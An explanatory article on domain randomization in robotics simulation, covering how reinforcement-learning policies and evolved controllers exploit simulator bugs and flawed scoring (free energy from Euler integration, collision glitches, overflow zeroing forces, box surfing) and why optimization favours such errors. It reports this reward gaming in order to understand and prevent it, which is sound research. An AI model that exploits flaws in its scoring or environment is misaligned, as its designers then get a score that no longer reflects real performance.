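# Domain randomization across simulators as a defense against exploiting simulator errors

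## What is domain randomization, and what is it meant to prevent?

Domain randomization is a method for training robots in simulation so that the learned behaviour still works on the real machine. Engineers often train a simulated robot to do a task first, such as walking or pushing things around a table, and then load the result onto the hardware. Because the simulated robot is never an exact copy of the real one, domain randomization uses many different simulations instead of one. Before each attempt, the simulator picks new random values for properties such as limb weight, floor grip and motor lag, and training looks for one behaviour that does well across all of them. The idea goes back to the 1990s, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes it as the dominant remedy for the mismatch between simulators and the world.

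### Practice in a physics engine

What the computer learns is a policy: a rule that turns the robot's observations, such as joint angles and speeds, into actions, such as a target angle for each joint. The rule is usually a neural network, a formula with a great many adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning nobody tells the network which actions are right. An engineer writes a reward instead, a score that the training program computes at every step from how the task is going. The learning algorithm tries out actions, records the reward that follows, and shifts the network's numbers so that better-paid actions become more likely. Over one attempt, or episode, the rewards add up to the return. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected return,

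J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything left to chance.

An untrained policy acts more or less at random and needs an enormous number of attempts to improve. Training on a real robot is slow and expensive, and it can break the robot or hurt somebody. A fall does no damage in a physics engine, which is a program that computes how simulated bodies move and touch. The engine takes the position and speed of every body and the forces at the joints, works out which bodies are in contact and how hard they press on one another, advances the simulation by a few thousandths of a second, and repeats. MuJoCo, Bullet and PhysX are well-known engines. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern simulators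 run thousands of robots at the same time on graphics processors.

A policy that does well in the engine often does worse on the robot. The difference is the reality gap. Wong, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators*, write it as

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π),

where ψ is any measure of success, taken once in simulation and once on hardware with the same policy. (Usage varies. Aljalbout and colleagues call this quantity the performance gap and keep "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments themselves.) Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace the mismatch to physical effects that the simulator leaves out, to numbers that somebody estimated badly, and to the small errors that creep in when a computer chops continuous motion into steps.

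### A wrong model, and a wrong model that pays

The same gap can come from two different failures. One is that the simulator is inaccurate. Friction is hard to model, and simulators often have too little of it. Muratore and colleagues note that a policy trained in such a simulator may send motor commands too weak to move the real robot. The policy learned a slightly wrong task, but nothing in the training steered it towards that mistake. Nearly any controller tuned in the same simulator, including one designed by hand, would have the same problem.

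The other failure is simulator exploitation, which means gaining simulated reward through behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. The learning algorithm has no information about which features of the simulator are real. If a flaw in the contact calculations increases reward, a search over millions of attempts is likely to find it for the same reason that it finds good solutions. Wong and colleagues cite navigation agents that exploited a setting that lets robots slide along walls they run into.

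The line between inaccurate and exploitable simulators is blurry, since a policy tuned to an unrealistically slippery floor already benefits a little from the slipperiness. Further training in a merely inaccurate simulator fits the policy more closely to values that are somewhat wrong. In an exploitable simulator, it also makes the search more likely to find the flaw, and then the simulated score can rise while the real one collapses.

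### The definition, and one turn of the loop

Write ξ for the list of a simulator's properties (masses, friction coefficients, delays and so on), J(π, ξ) for the expected return of policy π in the simulator with those properties, and ν for a probability distribution over such lists. Domain randomization looks for the policy

π* = argmax over π of E_{ξ∼ν}[ J(π, ξ) ],

that is, the policy with the highest return on average over simulators drawn from ν. That extra average over ξ is the key difference from ordinary reinforcement learning.

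A made-up example shows why the average matters. Suppose a normal gait scores 10 in every simulator, while a trick that depends on one contact setting scores 30 in simulators with that setting and 0 in the rest. In a single simulator with that setting, the trick scores higher, 30 to 10. If only one in ten sampled simulators has the setting, the trick averages 3 and the normal gait scores higher. If half of them have it, the trick averages 15 and again scores higher than the normal gait.

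The parameters in ξ depend on the task. Muratore and colleagues list the bodies' inertia and shape, friction and contact, motor delays and efficiency, sensor noise, and, for robots with cameras, colours, lighting and camera position. Many teams also push the simulated robot. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) trains a simulated humanoid with a random push every five seconds. It also redraws properties of the surroundings, body, joints and motor controller at every reset, and adds noise to the policy's observations.

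In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a policy in the MuJoCo simulator to make a seven-jointed arm push a puck to a target on a table. At the start of each episode, the program draws a target and a new set of dynamics, with 95 randomized parameters in all. Each link of the arm gets between a quarter and four times its default mass, and each joint between a fifth and twenty times its default damping. The puck weighs between 0.1 and 0.4 kilograms (the real one weighs about 0.2), and the table is between 73 and 77 centimetres high. These values stay fixed for the whole episode. The policy then acts 100 times, about once every 0.04 seconds, with a small random delay at each step and random noise on each reading. A step scores 0 if the puck is within 7 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise.

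When the episode ends, the program stores it along with the dynamics that produced it. It then pulls a batch of stored episodes, uses them to estimate which changes to the network would raise the expected return, and adjusts the network slightly in that direction. Before the next episode, it draws a new target and new dynamics for the arm. Training takes about 8,000 updates and 100 million samples, or roughly eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores. At 25 actions a second, a real arm would have to push without interruption for about 46 days to gather that many samples.

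The policy never receives the 95 numbers, though a second network, used only in training to estimate returns, does. Instead the policy has a memory, and it can infer what sort of dynamics it is dealing with from how the arm and puck have responded so far. Roboticists call this an adaptive policy. Memory complicates the earlier calculation about the trick, because a policy that has it could test for the faulty setting and use the trick only where it works. That would earn 30 in one draw out of ten and 10 in the rest, for an average of 12, which is more than honest walking earns. Whether this does any harm depends on how the real robot responds to the test.

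### What new numbers cannot reach

Every item on that list is a number, and every episode runs in MuJoCo. Varying numbers within one engine is parameter randomization, which can only address errors that some number controls. *Physical AI* (2026) rightly distinguishes errors in simulated dynamics caused by inaccurate parameters from those caused by a missing mechanism.

The second kind is a structural error, which is an error in the simulator's equations or code that no parameter setting can remove. For instance, most robot simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, so a simulated rubber fingertip doesn't flatten against what it grips as a real one would, and changing its friction coefficient doesn't fix that. The survey *World Models* (2026) offers structural error as the reason randomization alone is often not enough for errors in dynamics.

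One response is multi-engine training, in which a single policy trains on several engines at once, so that the contact calculations themselves differ between episodes. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this for a humanoid robot with the simulators IsaacGym, IsaacSim and Genesis. Multi-engine training helps to the extent that the engines have different errors.

Averaging across simulators does not penalize a policy for exploiting a shared error, one that every simulator makes in the same way. For example, when a robot accelerates hard, its battery voltage sags and the motors deliver less torque than usual. Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulators rarely model this, because the behaviour is nonlinear and depends on the battery's history. If no simulator in the training set models it, a jump that needs full torque at the last moment would succeed in all of them and fail on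 the robot. The scoring rule can also be wrong. *Physical AI* describes a success test that credits a part pushed in to the right depth, even though it would not hold in a real fixture. If every simulator uses that test, the trick in the example above earns 30 in every draw, so averaging over more draws does not lower its score.

### Jakobi's argument about noise

Peng and colleagues draw new dynamics for each episode and keep most of them fixed until it ends. Muratore and colleagues call this the most common practice and say that it lacks a rigorous justification. An informal justification, much older than deep learning, comes from evolutionary robotics, where a program scores a population of small neural networks in simulation, keeps and mutates the better ones, and repeats.

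In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers in simulation for the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. (The title used "reality gap" fifteen years before the 2010 paper that Muratore and colleagues credit with coining the term.) Some simulations had no noise on sensors and motors, some had the amount measured on the real robot, and some had double that. The researchers then ran the controllers on the robot and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. The average scores for obstacle avoidance were 6.2 with no noise, 8 with realistic noise and 6.8 with doubled noise. For steering towards a lamp, they were 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. The scores are weak evidence because they are subjective and based on five runs per condition.

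Two of the controllers failed on the real robot because they relied on the unrealistic noise levels in their simulations. One, from the noiseless simulation, scored well there by always turning exactly ninety degrees, which kept it circling the room indefinitely. The real robot never turned exactly ninety degrees, and because the controller was blind on one side, it hit things. Another, from the doubled-noise simulation, drove forward only when a random jolt pushed both of its light sensors over a threshold at once. Such jolts were rarer on the real robot, so it jittered from side to side and made little headway.

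So a search can exploit noise too, provided the noise is always there. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that features have to vary between trials, so that no version of a feature is dependable. He divides a simulator into two parts. The "base set" is what the engineer means to model, such as how the wheels respond to a motor signal. The "implementation aspects" are everything included only because the program needed some value there. In his account, a controller will transfer if it ignores the implementation aspects entirely and tolerates modest errors in the base set. The engineer therefore randomizes the implementation aspects so heavily that relying on them fails, and varies the base set a little so that the controller has to tolerate errors in it.

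Jakobi tested this with a deliberately crude simulation of about 300 lines of code. A Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulation replaced the junction with two separate corridors. It ran the robot down the first, then placed it in the middle of the second, turned by ninety degrees. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so whenever the sensors came within range of that stretch of wall, the program returned high values on some trials, low values on others and random values on the rest. On the real robot, the evolved controller made the correct turn in all 60 trials. In a second experiment, a robot with a camera steered to a triangle rather than a square in 195 of 200 trials. Jakobi applied both kinds of variation at once, so it is unclear from these results how much each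 contributed.

Jakobi hypothesized that, given the right variation, it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is. But he attached conditions that still apply. With too much variation, no reliable controller evolves. Implementation aspects can be hard to spot, and an engineer will not randomize one they have missed. The argument also holds only if the varied versions of a feature have nothing in common, so that they share no error.

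### Images first, then dynamics

Domain randomization entered deep learning through work on images. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image, using only training images from MuJoCo's fairly plain renderer. In each image, the table, floor, objects and robot had random flat colours, gradients or checks. The lighting varied, the camera shifted by a few centimetres, and the scene included up to ten irrelevant objects. The images did not look realistic, but the team hoped that, with enough variety, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation".

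The detectors worked fairly well on real images, with an average error of about 1.5 centimetres on 480 webcam photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on simulated images. Their accuracy depended on varied training images. It dropped badly with fewer than 1,000 textures, and leaving irrelevant objects out of training raised the error on real scenes that contained them from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. A robot arm that used the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, many of them in heavy clutter.

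This network learned from labelled pictures and had no reward to gain by odd behaviour, so the experiment is much more relevant to unfamiliar conditions than to exploitation. Later in 2017, Peng and colleagues applied the same approach to dynamics, with policies that did learn from reward. Part of their stated motive was that such policies are prone to exploit a simulator's idiosyncrasies. Their policy worked on a real robot arm without further training.

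### Two aims that can come apart

Roboticists have since used the method for both purposes, often without separating them. Muratore and colleagues write that the distribution ν can represent the engineer's uncertainty about the real robot, or it can serve to stop the learner from overfitting to any one simulator.

On the first reading, the aim is coverage. The engineer does not know the puck's friction, so they train the policy across a range wide enough that it should contain the true value. For this to work, the true value must lie in or near the range, and the policy must cope with all the values in it.

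Preventing exploitation instead requires the error to change from draw to draw, by enough and often enough that behaviour which depends on it does worse on average. The range need not contain the true value. Jakobi's random readings at the missing junction did not resemble a junction and did not have to, since they were meant to be useless. A friction range that brackets the real value does nothing about a contact solver flaw that is present at every friction, so a team can get the coverage right and still end up with a policy that exploits the engine. The success rate on the real robot, which is the usual headline figure, goes up when randomization serves either aim, so an engineer cannot tell from it alone which one was met.

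## How have policies exploited errors in simulators?

Most of the known cases come from researchers' anecdotes about experiments that went wrong. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, all from people who work with evolutionary search, the method Jakobi also used, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and mutates them. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) added 26 more in *AI Finds A Way*, many of them from reinforcement learning. Only some of the anecdotes involve a faulty simulator. In those, the fault is in how the simulator calculates motion over time, handles collisions or stores very large numbers, or in rules that the experimenters added on top of a physics engine.

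The location of an error in a simulator affects what would stop policies from exploiting it. Randomizing parameter values or switching to a different engine might be enough, or the code itself might need repair. Only one of the teams below, in 2026, compared these remedies by experiment. For every other case, the remedies are inferred from how the error worked, and nobody tested them.

### A wrong goal in a correct simulator

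Some famous cases that look like simulator exploitation instead exploit the way the task is scored. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures with bodies made of connected blocks and small neural networks that applied torques at the joints. To get them to walk, he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but the creatures became tall and stiff and fell over. Some somersaulted to keep moving.

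The mistake here was in the score, which rewarded speed without excluding speed gained by falling. The physics was right, since a real tower of the same shape would also topple, turning its potential energy into speed. Sims therefore kept the physics and changed the test. He first let each creature collapse with friction and muscles switched off, and began scoring only once its centre of mass had stopped sinking.

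Peter Krcah had the same trouble twice with creatures meant to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some creatures won by being tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. This produced a creature with a heavy "head" on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air and gave it a score nearly ten times better than before.

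Domain randomization would probably have done nothing about either trick. Toppling earns reward in any simulator with gravity, even a perfect one, and would also earn it on a real robot, so there is no reality gap to close. If a behaviour would earn the same score on a real machine, the goal is wrong.

In a more recent case, Batra and colleagues (2024) removed the usual rule that ends a trial when a simulated humanoid's torso drops too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues list this among exploits of weaknesses in an environment. But a person can also shuffle along the floor, and their account doesn't show that the motion needed false physics, so it is unclear whether the humanoid exploited a simulator error.

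### Numerical integration

To get from one time step to the next, a physics engine needs a rule, and the simplest is Euler's method. For a step of length h,

new position = old position + h × old velocity
new velocity = old velocity + h × old acceleration.

The Euler rule treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step. This is nearly true for slow movements but not for fast ones, and the resulting errors can add energy. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, each step multiplies the system's energy by exactly 1 + h²ω², where h is the length of the step in seconds and ω is 2π times the number of bounces per second. At 1,000 steps a second, a weight that bounces once a second gains about 4% in energy every second. If it bounces ten times a second, its energy grows about fiftyfold every second, even though no force has supplied any.

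Sims's simulator at first used Euler's method. The error in this method grows with how much the motion changes within one step, for a swimming creature as for a spring. When Sims selected creatures for swimming speed, some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. According to Lehman and colleagues, the integration errors added up to free energy, which drove the creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

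Randomizing the creatures' mass or the drag of the water would probably not have helped, because every draw would still have used Euler's method and twitching would still have given them free energy. Randomizing the step length would have changed the size of the error, but this would only have made the free energy larger in some draws and smaller in others. Twitching would not have put a creature at a disadvantage in any draw, so this fails Jakobi's condition that the varied versions of a feature have nothing in common.

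A more accurate integration method would likely have removed the benefit of the exploit. Sims patched the exploit, and the finished simulator used such a method, which adjusts the step length based on an estimate of its error. Training on the old and new engines together would have been a weaker remedy, because a large enough gain in one engine can still give the exploit the highest average score.

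### Collision handling

Solid objects can overlap in a simulator, unlike in reality. At each step, the engine checks which bodies have sunk into one another and pushes them apart with a force that approximates real contact. If the engine gets the overlap wrong, or lets it become too deep, the push can add energy that nothing in the scene supplied.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a bug in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when it knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way. Sims fixed this bug too. Whether randomization would have prevented the exploit depends on how exact the knock had to be, which the published account leaves open. Small random changes to limb lengths or starting poses would have made the exploit unreliable only if the knock had to be very precise, and even then a controller that senses its limbs might have corrected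 its aim. A different engine would very likely not have had this bug.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved simulated soft robots built out of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of its time step by the number of cells in the body, using shorter steps for bodies with more cells because it treated them as less stable. Evolution then favoured robots with few cells, which got long steps. Within one such step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the floor before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them back out, the robot bounced, and the cycle repeated. This vibration moved the robots across the ground surprisingly fast.

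The long step mattered so much because it let a cell sink further into the floor. To use invented numbers, a cell moving down at 1 metre per second sinks at most 1 millimetre during a one-millisecond step, but it can sink 10 millimetres during a ten-millisecond step. If the floor pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so a step ten times as long can return a hundred times the energy.

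The team repaired the simulator by increasing the damping at ground contact, raising the minimum body size, and changing how the time step was calculated so that bodies sank in less.

Of the older cases, this is the one where randomization alone might have helped a good deal. Robots gained from shrinking because the simulator used longer time steps for smaller bodies. If it had instead chosen the step length at random for every robot, shrinking would no longer have made the simulation coarser. Robots of any size might still have gained from vibrating whenever they were given a long step, so the range would have had to consist mostly of short ones. Randomizing only friction and stiffness would not have fixed the problem.

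Simulated robots in the video game NERO exploited a similar flaw in Torque, a commercial game engine. Players train the robots and place walls for them to walk around. During development, the robots evolved a wiggle that used a little-known bug in the engine to climb straight up the walls. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots went back to walking around them. Switching to a different engine would presumably have stopped the climbing too, since the bug was specific to Torque.

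### Numbers too large to store

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller sets the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft while putting little stress on the airframe, the hook, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost immediately.

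The controllers in Feldt's aircraft-landing simulation worked by braking far too hard. A computer reserves a fixed amount of space for a number, and in this simulation a force too large for its space could roll over to zero, like a car's odometer after its last digit. The program therefore sometimes recorded no force, and so no stress on the aircraft, and gave a perfect score to a landing that a real aircraft would not have survived.

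The trick worked even on simulated heavy bombers, which suggests that randomizing aircraft weights would not have been much of an obstacle, though Lehman and colleagues do not say whether a single controller had to handle many different aircraft. If the simulator had stored forces in a form that cannot roll over, it would have returned a huge force and a terrible score. A one-line check on the size of the number would also have prevented the trick from scoring well. Lehman and colleagues mention no specific repair, but they report that the episode led Feldt to propose using evolution to find software bugs.

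Overflow played a different role in an experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner in MuJoCo whose reward is its forward speed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used an existing planner called PETS. It trains several neural networks to predict what MuJoCo will do next, uses those predictions to compare action sequences, and carries out the most promising one in MuJoCo. It then adds the outcome to its training data. Experts had chosen PETS's many settings by hand, including the learning rate and how far ahead to plan, but Zhang and colleagues let a program tune them.

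With the tuned settings, some cheetahs stopped running and began to cartwheel. In their blog post *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain that a stumble could turn into a successful cartwheel, and that repeated cartwheels built up much more speed than running. The five best cheetahs in the most successful tuning experiment averaged a score of about 50,000. In another experiment, where most cheetahs kept running, typical final scores were around 10,000. Some cheetahs became so fast that MuJoCo's calculated accelerations overflowed and the simulation broke down.

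The reward came from the cartwheels, and the overflow eventually stopped the score from rising. The cartwheels seem to mix the two kinds of failure. The goal was wrong in that a reward for speed does not exclude cartwheels, but speed that grows without limit is a simulator error, because no real motor could deliver it. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a bug that lets the forward speed go to infinity, but they do not trace it to any part of the code.

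Without that diagnosis, it is hard to say what would have helped. If the extra speed depended on one particular value for friction or bounciness, randomizing those values could have removed it. If it came from the way MuJoCo handles contacts at high speed, the flaw would have been present at every setting. Replaying the cartwheels in another engine would have been an easy way to find out. The team reported no fix, and Lambert and colleagues concluded that the field needed new simulators and new tasks.

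PETS does average its predicted scores over several networks, which looks a little like domain randomization. But all of the networks learned from the same MuJoCo data, so they had every reason to agree that cartwheels pay. That is a shared error in the plainest sense. (Learned simulators also make errors of their own, which a policy can exploit separately.)

One variant of the tuning program avoided the cartwheels by accident. Whenever a cheetah's performance dropped sharply, this variant returned it to an earlier checkpoint. A cheetah had to stumble before it could learn to roll, so the variant kept undoing that first step, at least when it tuned the planner's search settings.

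### Rules written on top of the engine

Experimenters define what an agent may do in a simulator, and their rules can be wrong even when the physics engine is right. In the best-known example, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders receive +1 at each step when no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. The players can grab boxes and ramps or lock them in place, and the hiders get a head start.

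After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it across the floor to the shelter. The researchers, who called this box surfing, had expected the contest to end once the hiders locked the ramps away.

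Box surfing works because the hide-and-seek players move by applying a force directly to themselves, whether or not they are touching the ground, and nothing receives the opposite push. When a player stands on a box and holds on to it, that force moves both of them. A real person walks by pushing backwards against the ground. Someone who stands on a box and holds on to it cannot drag it along by pushing against it, because the push on the person and the push on the box cancel out.

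Randomizing friction or box weights would have made box surfing faster in some games and slower in others, but still possible in most. The same movement rule in PhysX or Bullet would allow the same ride, so surfing would also have seemed perfectly reliable in multi-engine training. Only changing the rule would have removed it, for example by letting players push only while they are on the ground.

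Baker and colleagues made no such change and treated the seekers' box surfing as the fifth of six stages of strategy. In the sixth stage, the hiders countered it by learning to lock every box before they built their shelter.

The same experiment gives some direct evidence against randomization as a defense, because box surfing emerged only in the more varied games. Baker and colleagues randomized the layout of the game, including the walls, the number of players and the boxes, then gradually reduced the variation. As long as the walls were random, all six stages appeared, even with one player per team and seven boxes of fixed shape. Without walls, only four stages appeared, or two when the team size was fixed as well. The comparison isn't clean, because removing the walls also changes what players can hide behind. The randomization also changed only the layout and left the faulty rule the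 same in every game. Still, variety that doesn't alter an error can give a search more chances to find it.

Early on, hiders also picked up an object as a shield and ran away forever across an endless floor. The team added walls around the play area, as Dharna and colleagues describe, and a 10-point penalty for going too far outside it. Hiders also stopped seekers from using ramps by pushing the ramps into a corner at an angle that forced them through the wall. Seekers launched themselves by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle, according to a summary by the technology site Packt Hub. The ramp tricks relied on MuJoCo's contact calculations rather than the movement rule, so they might well have failed in a second engine.

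### A comparison of remedies in PhysX

The newer engines that run on GPUs also have contact errors. *Booster Gym* (2025), a framework for training humanoid robots to walk, uses Isaac Gym and notes that Isaac Gym's PhysX engine estimates contact forces less accurately. It describes design choices meant to reduce the effect of these errors but does not report a policy exploiting them.

In October 2026, Zhou, Wu and colleagues provided much better evidence in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* by tracing one PhysX error to its source. They were testing robot policies on standard simulated tasks, such as putting a can into a basket. Sometimes a policy placed the can correctly and let go, and the can then shot out of the basket. In one episode, its speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second within a single four-millisecond step, with no part of the robot touching it.

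The cause was a fixed threshold in the code. PhysX uses triangles to calculate the distance between two objects, and it discarded any triangle smaller than about 1.7 square centimetres as too small to be meaningful. Thin basket walls consist of small pieces that fell below this threshold. PhysX therefore calculated that the can was about two centimetres inside the wall when the two were not touching. It corrected this false overlap in one step, which threw the can out.

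Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 slightly different positions, without a robot, and changed one factor at a time. They counted the can as thrown if it left at 1 metre per second or more and ended up at least 4 centimetres away.

| Engine and setting | Can thrown | Exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, the benchmark's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s |
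| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, overlaps removed faster | 42% | 1.99 m/s |

Mass is one of the first things an engineer would randomize, but a tenfold change in it made almost no difference. The maximum speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies did matter. In principle, one could randomize that too, but when the researchers kept the 1 metre per second cap on for whole episodes, one policy's success rate at putting objects into a basket fell from 90% to 50%.

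Switching to MuJoCo, which removes an overlap over several steps, nearly solved the problem. With a different setting, however, MuJoCo threw the can in 42% of positions. Two engines with similar settings can therefore fail in similar ways, which could undermine any plan to rely on their differences.

The code repair worked best. Using the smaller threshold from a later version of PhysX reduced the number of the benchmark's scripted demonstrations with such an error from 18 to 1 on the can task, and from 6 to 0 on a task with stacked bowls. The LingBot-VA policy then succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts on five container tasks, up from 89.

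For the most part, policies suffered from this error and had not learned to exploit it, but it could also help them. On the same five tasks, LingBot-VA had 19 successful episodes that contained a false contact, and in some of them the can may have flown out and landed back in the basket. When the researchers replayed these episodes with the ejection slowed down, 10 of them failed, so those successes look like luck. A policy trained on reward in the same simulator would still be rewarded for them and might learn to produce them reliably.

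### How common are such exploits?

Nobody knows how often policies exploit simulator errors. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues also chose their cases for being surprising. Neither collection includes a count of the experiments in which nothing odd happened, so neither gives a rate. OpenAI, where most of the hide-and-seek team worked, wrote that agents exploit the environment or the physics engine "quite often", but gave no number.

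Zhou and colleagues report how many episodes they audited, but they counted suspicious contacts rather than exploits. Their detector flagged 80 of 2,060 LingBot-VA episodes in PhysX. In two benchmarks that run on MuJoCo, it flagged 2 of 400 episodes and 5 of 300, but the policies and tasks were different, so the difference in rates can't be attributed to the physics engines alone.

Few of these cases were also tested on real robots. Sims's creatures, HalfCheetah and the hide-and-seek players have no physical counterparts, so nobody could have seen them fail outside simulation. Jakobi's two Khepera controllers, however, had come to depend on unrealistic noise and failed on a real robot.

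The stories probably overstate how often a search finds something spectacular, since dull experiments don't make good anecdotes, but they may understate how often policies exploit errors in subtle ways. People noticed the flying creatures and the cartwheels because they looked absurd or because a score was too good to believe. If a walking robot gets 5% of its speed from an error in simulated contact, it just looks like it walks well, so the error is easy to miss.

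## Why does optimization favour a simulator's errors?

A policy's score in simulation equals its score on the real robot plus its reality gap. Training maximizes the sum, so a point of reality gap counts for as much as a point of real performance. The simulated score of the policy that training selects therefore tends to be too high, even if the simulator underrates as many policies as it overrates.

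Suppose an engineer has a set of equally good walking policies. Each would average 100 points over a whole family of simulators, but its score varies between simulators with a standard deviation of 5. The engineer estimates each policy's average by running it in 25 simulators drawn at random. These estimates have a standard deviation of 1, and although each is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest is nearly always too high. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest estimate will be about 101.5 on average among 10 policies and about 103.2 among 1,000, so searching through more policies raises the winning score without finding a better policy.

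Operations researchers worked this out before roboticists did. In *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) proved a general version for planning problems, such as deciding how much generating capacity to build before demand is known. In *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018) applied it to robots that learn in randomized simulators.

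### Why the best score on a sample is too high

As before, J(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π in the simulator with properties ξ, and ν is the distribution that the simulators come from. Call the policy's average over the whole family its family score:

J̄(π) = E_{ξ∼ν}[ J(π, ξ) ].

Computing this exactly would usually take infinitely many simulators, so training uses n of them and works with a sample score:

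Ĵₙ(π) = (1/n) · [ J(π, ξ₁) + … + J(π, ξₙ) ].

For a policy that somebody picked before drawing the sample, the sample score is right on average:

E[ Ĵₙ(π) ] = J̄(π),

where E is the average over all the samples that one might draw. But training picks the policy after the draw. In any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy π:

max over π′ of Ĵₙ(π′) ≥ Ĵₙ(π).

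Since this holds in every sample, it also holds on average:

E[ max over π′ of Ĵₙ(π′) ] ≥ E[ Ĵₙ(π) ] = J̄(π).

The left side does not depend on π, so it is at least as large as J̄(π) for every policy, including the one with the best family score:

E[ max over π′ of Ĵₙ(π′) ] ≥ max over π of J̄(π).

Taking a maximum is a convex operation, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the maxima is never less than the maximum of the average. The simulation optimization bias, bₙ, is the first quantity minus the second.

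Mak and colleagues attribute the bias to "inside information". With n = 1, for instance, the optimizer fits the policy to the one sampled simulator, as if that simulator were known in advance. The proof requires the expected scores to exist, but they need not change smoothly with the policy or have a single peak, so it covers neural networks. It also assumes that the optimizer finds the best policy for the sample. Real training usually doesn't, which can make the overestimate smaller.

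### Why the bias cannot grow with more simulators

Take n + 1 simulators and leave out one at a time. This gives n + 1 overlapping groups of n simulators each. Every simulator is in the same number of groups, so a policy's average over all the simulators equals the average of its group scores:

Ĵₙ₊₁(π) = (1/(n+1)) · [ Ĵ⁽¹⁾(π) + … + Ĵ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾(π) ],

where Ĵ⁽ⁱ⁾(π) is the score on the group that lacks simulator i. To maximize the left side, the optimizer has to choose one policy for all the groups. It would do at least as well if it could choose a separate policy for each group:

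max Ĵₙ₊₁ ≤ (1/(n+1)) · [ max Ĵ⁽¹⁾ + … + max Ĵ⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ ].

Each group is itself a random sample of n simulators, so every term in the brackets has the same expected value, E[max Ĵₙ]. Their average has that expected value too:

E[ max Ĵₙ₊₁ ] ≤ E[ max Ĵₙ ].

The best family score is the same whatever n is. Subtracting it from both sides gives bₙ₊₁ ≤ bₙ.

In the made-up example from earlier, the gait scores 10 in every simulator, while the trick scores 30 in one simulator out of ten and 0 in the rest. Averaged across the family of simulators, the gait scores 10 and the trick scores 3.

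| Simulators in the sample | Best sample score, on average | Bias | How often the trick wins | Winner's family score, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 10% | 9.3 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 1.1 | 19% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 0.3 | 5% | 9.6 |
| 10 | 10.03 | 0.03 | 1% | 9.9 |

As the number of simulators grows, the bias keeps falling, but the winning policy doesn't always get better. With two simulators, the trick wins if either has the faulty setting, because an average score of 15 still beats 10. It therefore wins more often than with one simulator, though by a smaller margin. The theorem limits only the average overestimate in the winning score, so a slightly larger sample of simulators can still produce a worse policy.

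### The catapult

In 2019 the same group illustrated the bias with a catapult. The player must choose one setting without knowing whether the catapult is on Mars or Venus. Gravity is about 2.4 times as strong on Venus, so a projectile launched at the same speed goes much further on Mars. The best compromise depends on how likely each planet is, and the proportions in a finite sample usually differ slightly from those odds. Even if the two planets were equally likely, 30 draws would split 15 to 15 only about one time in seven. The optimizer then tunes the setting towards whichever planet is overrepresented in the sample, and scores it on the same sample.

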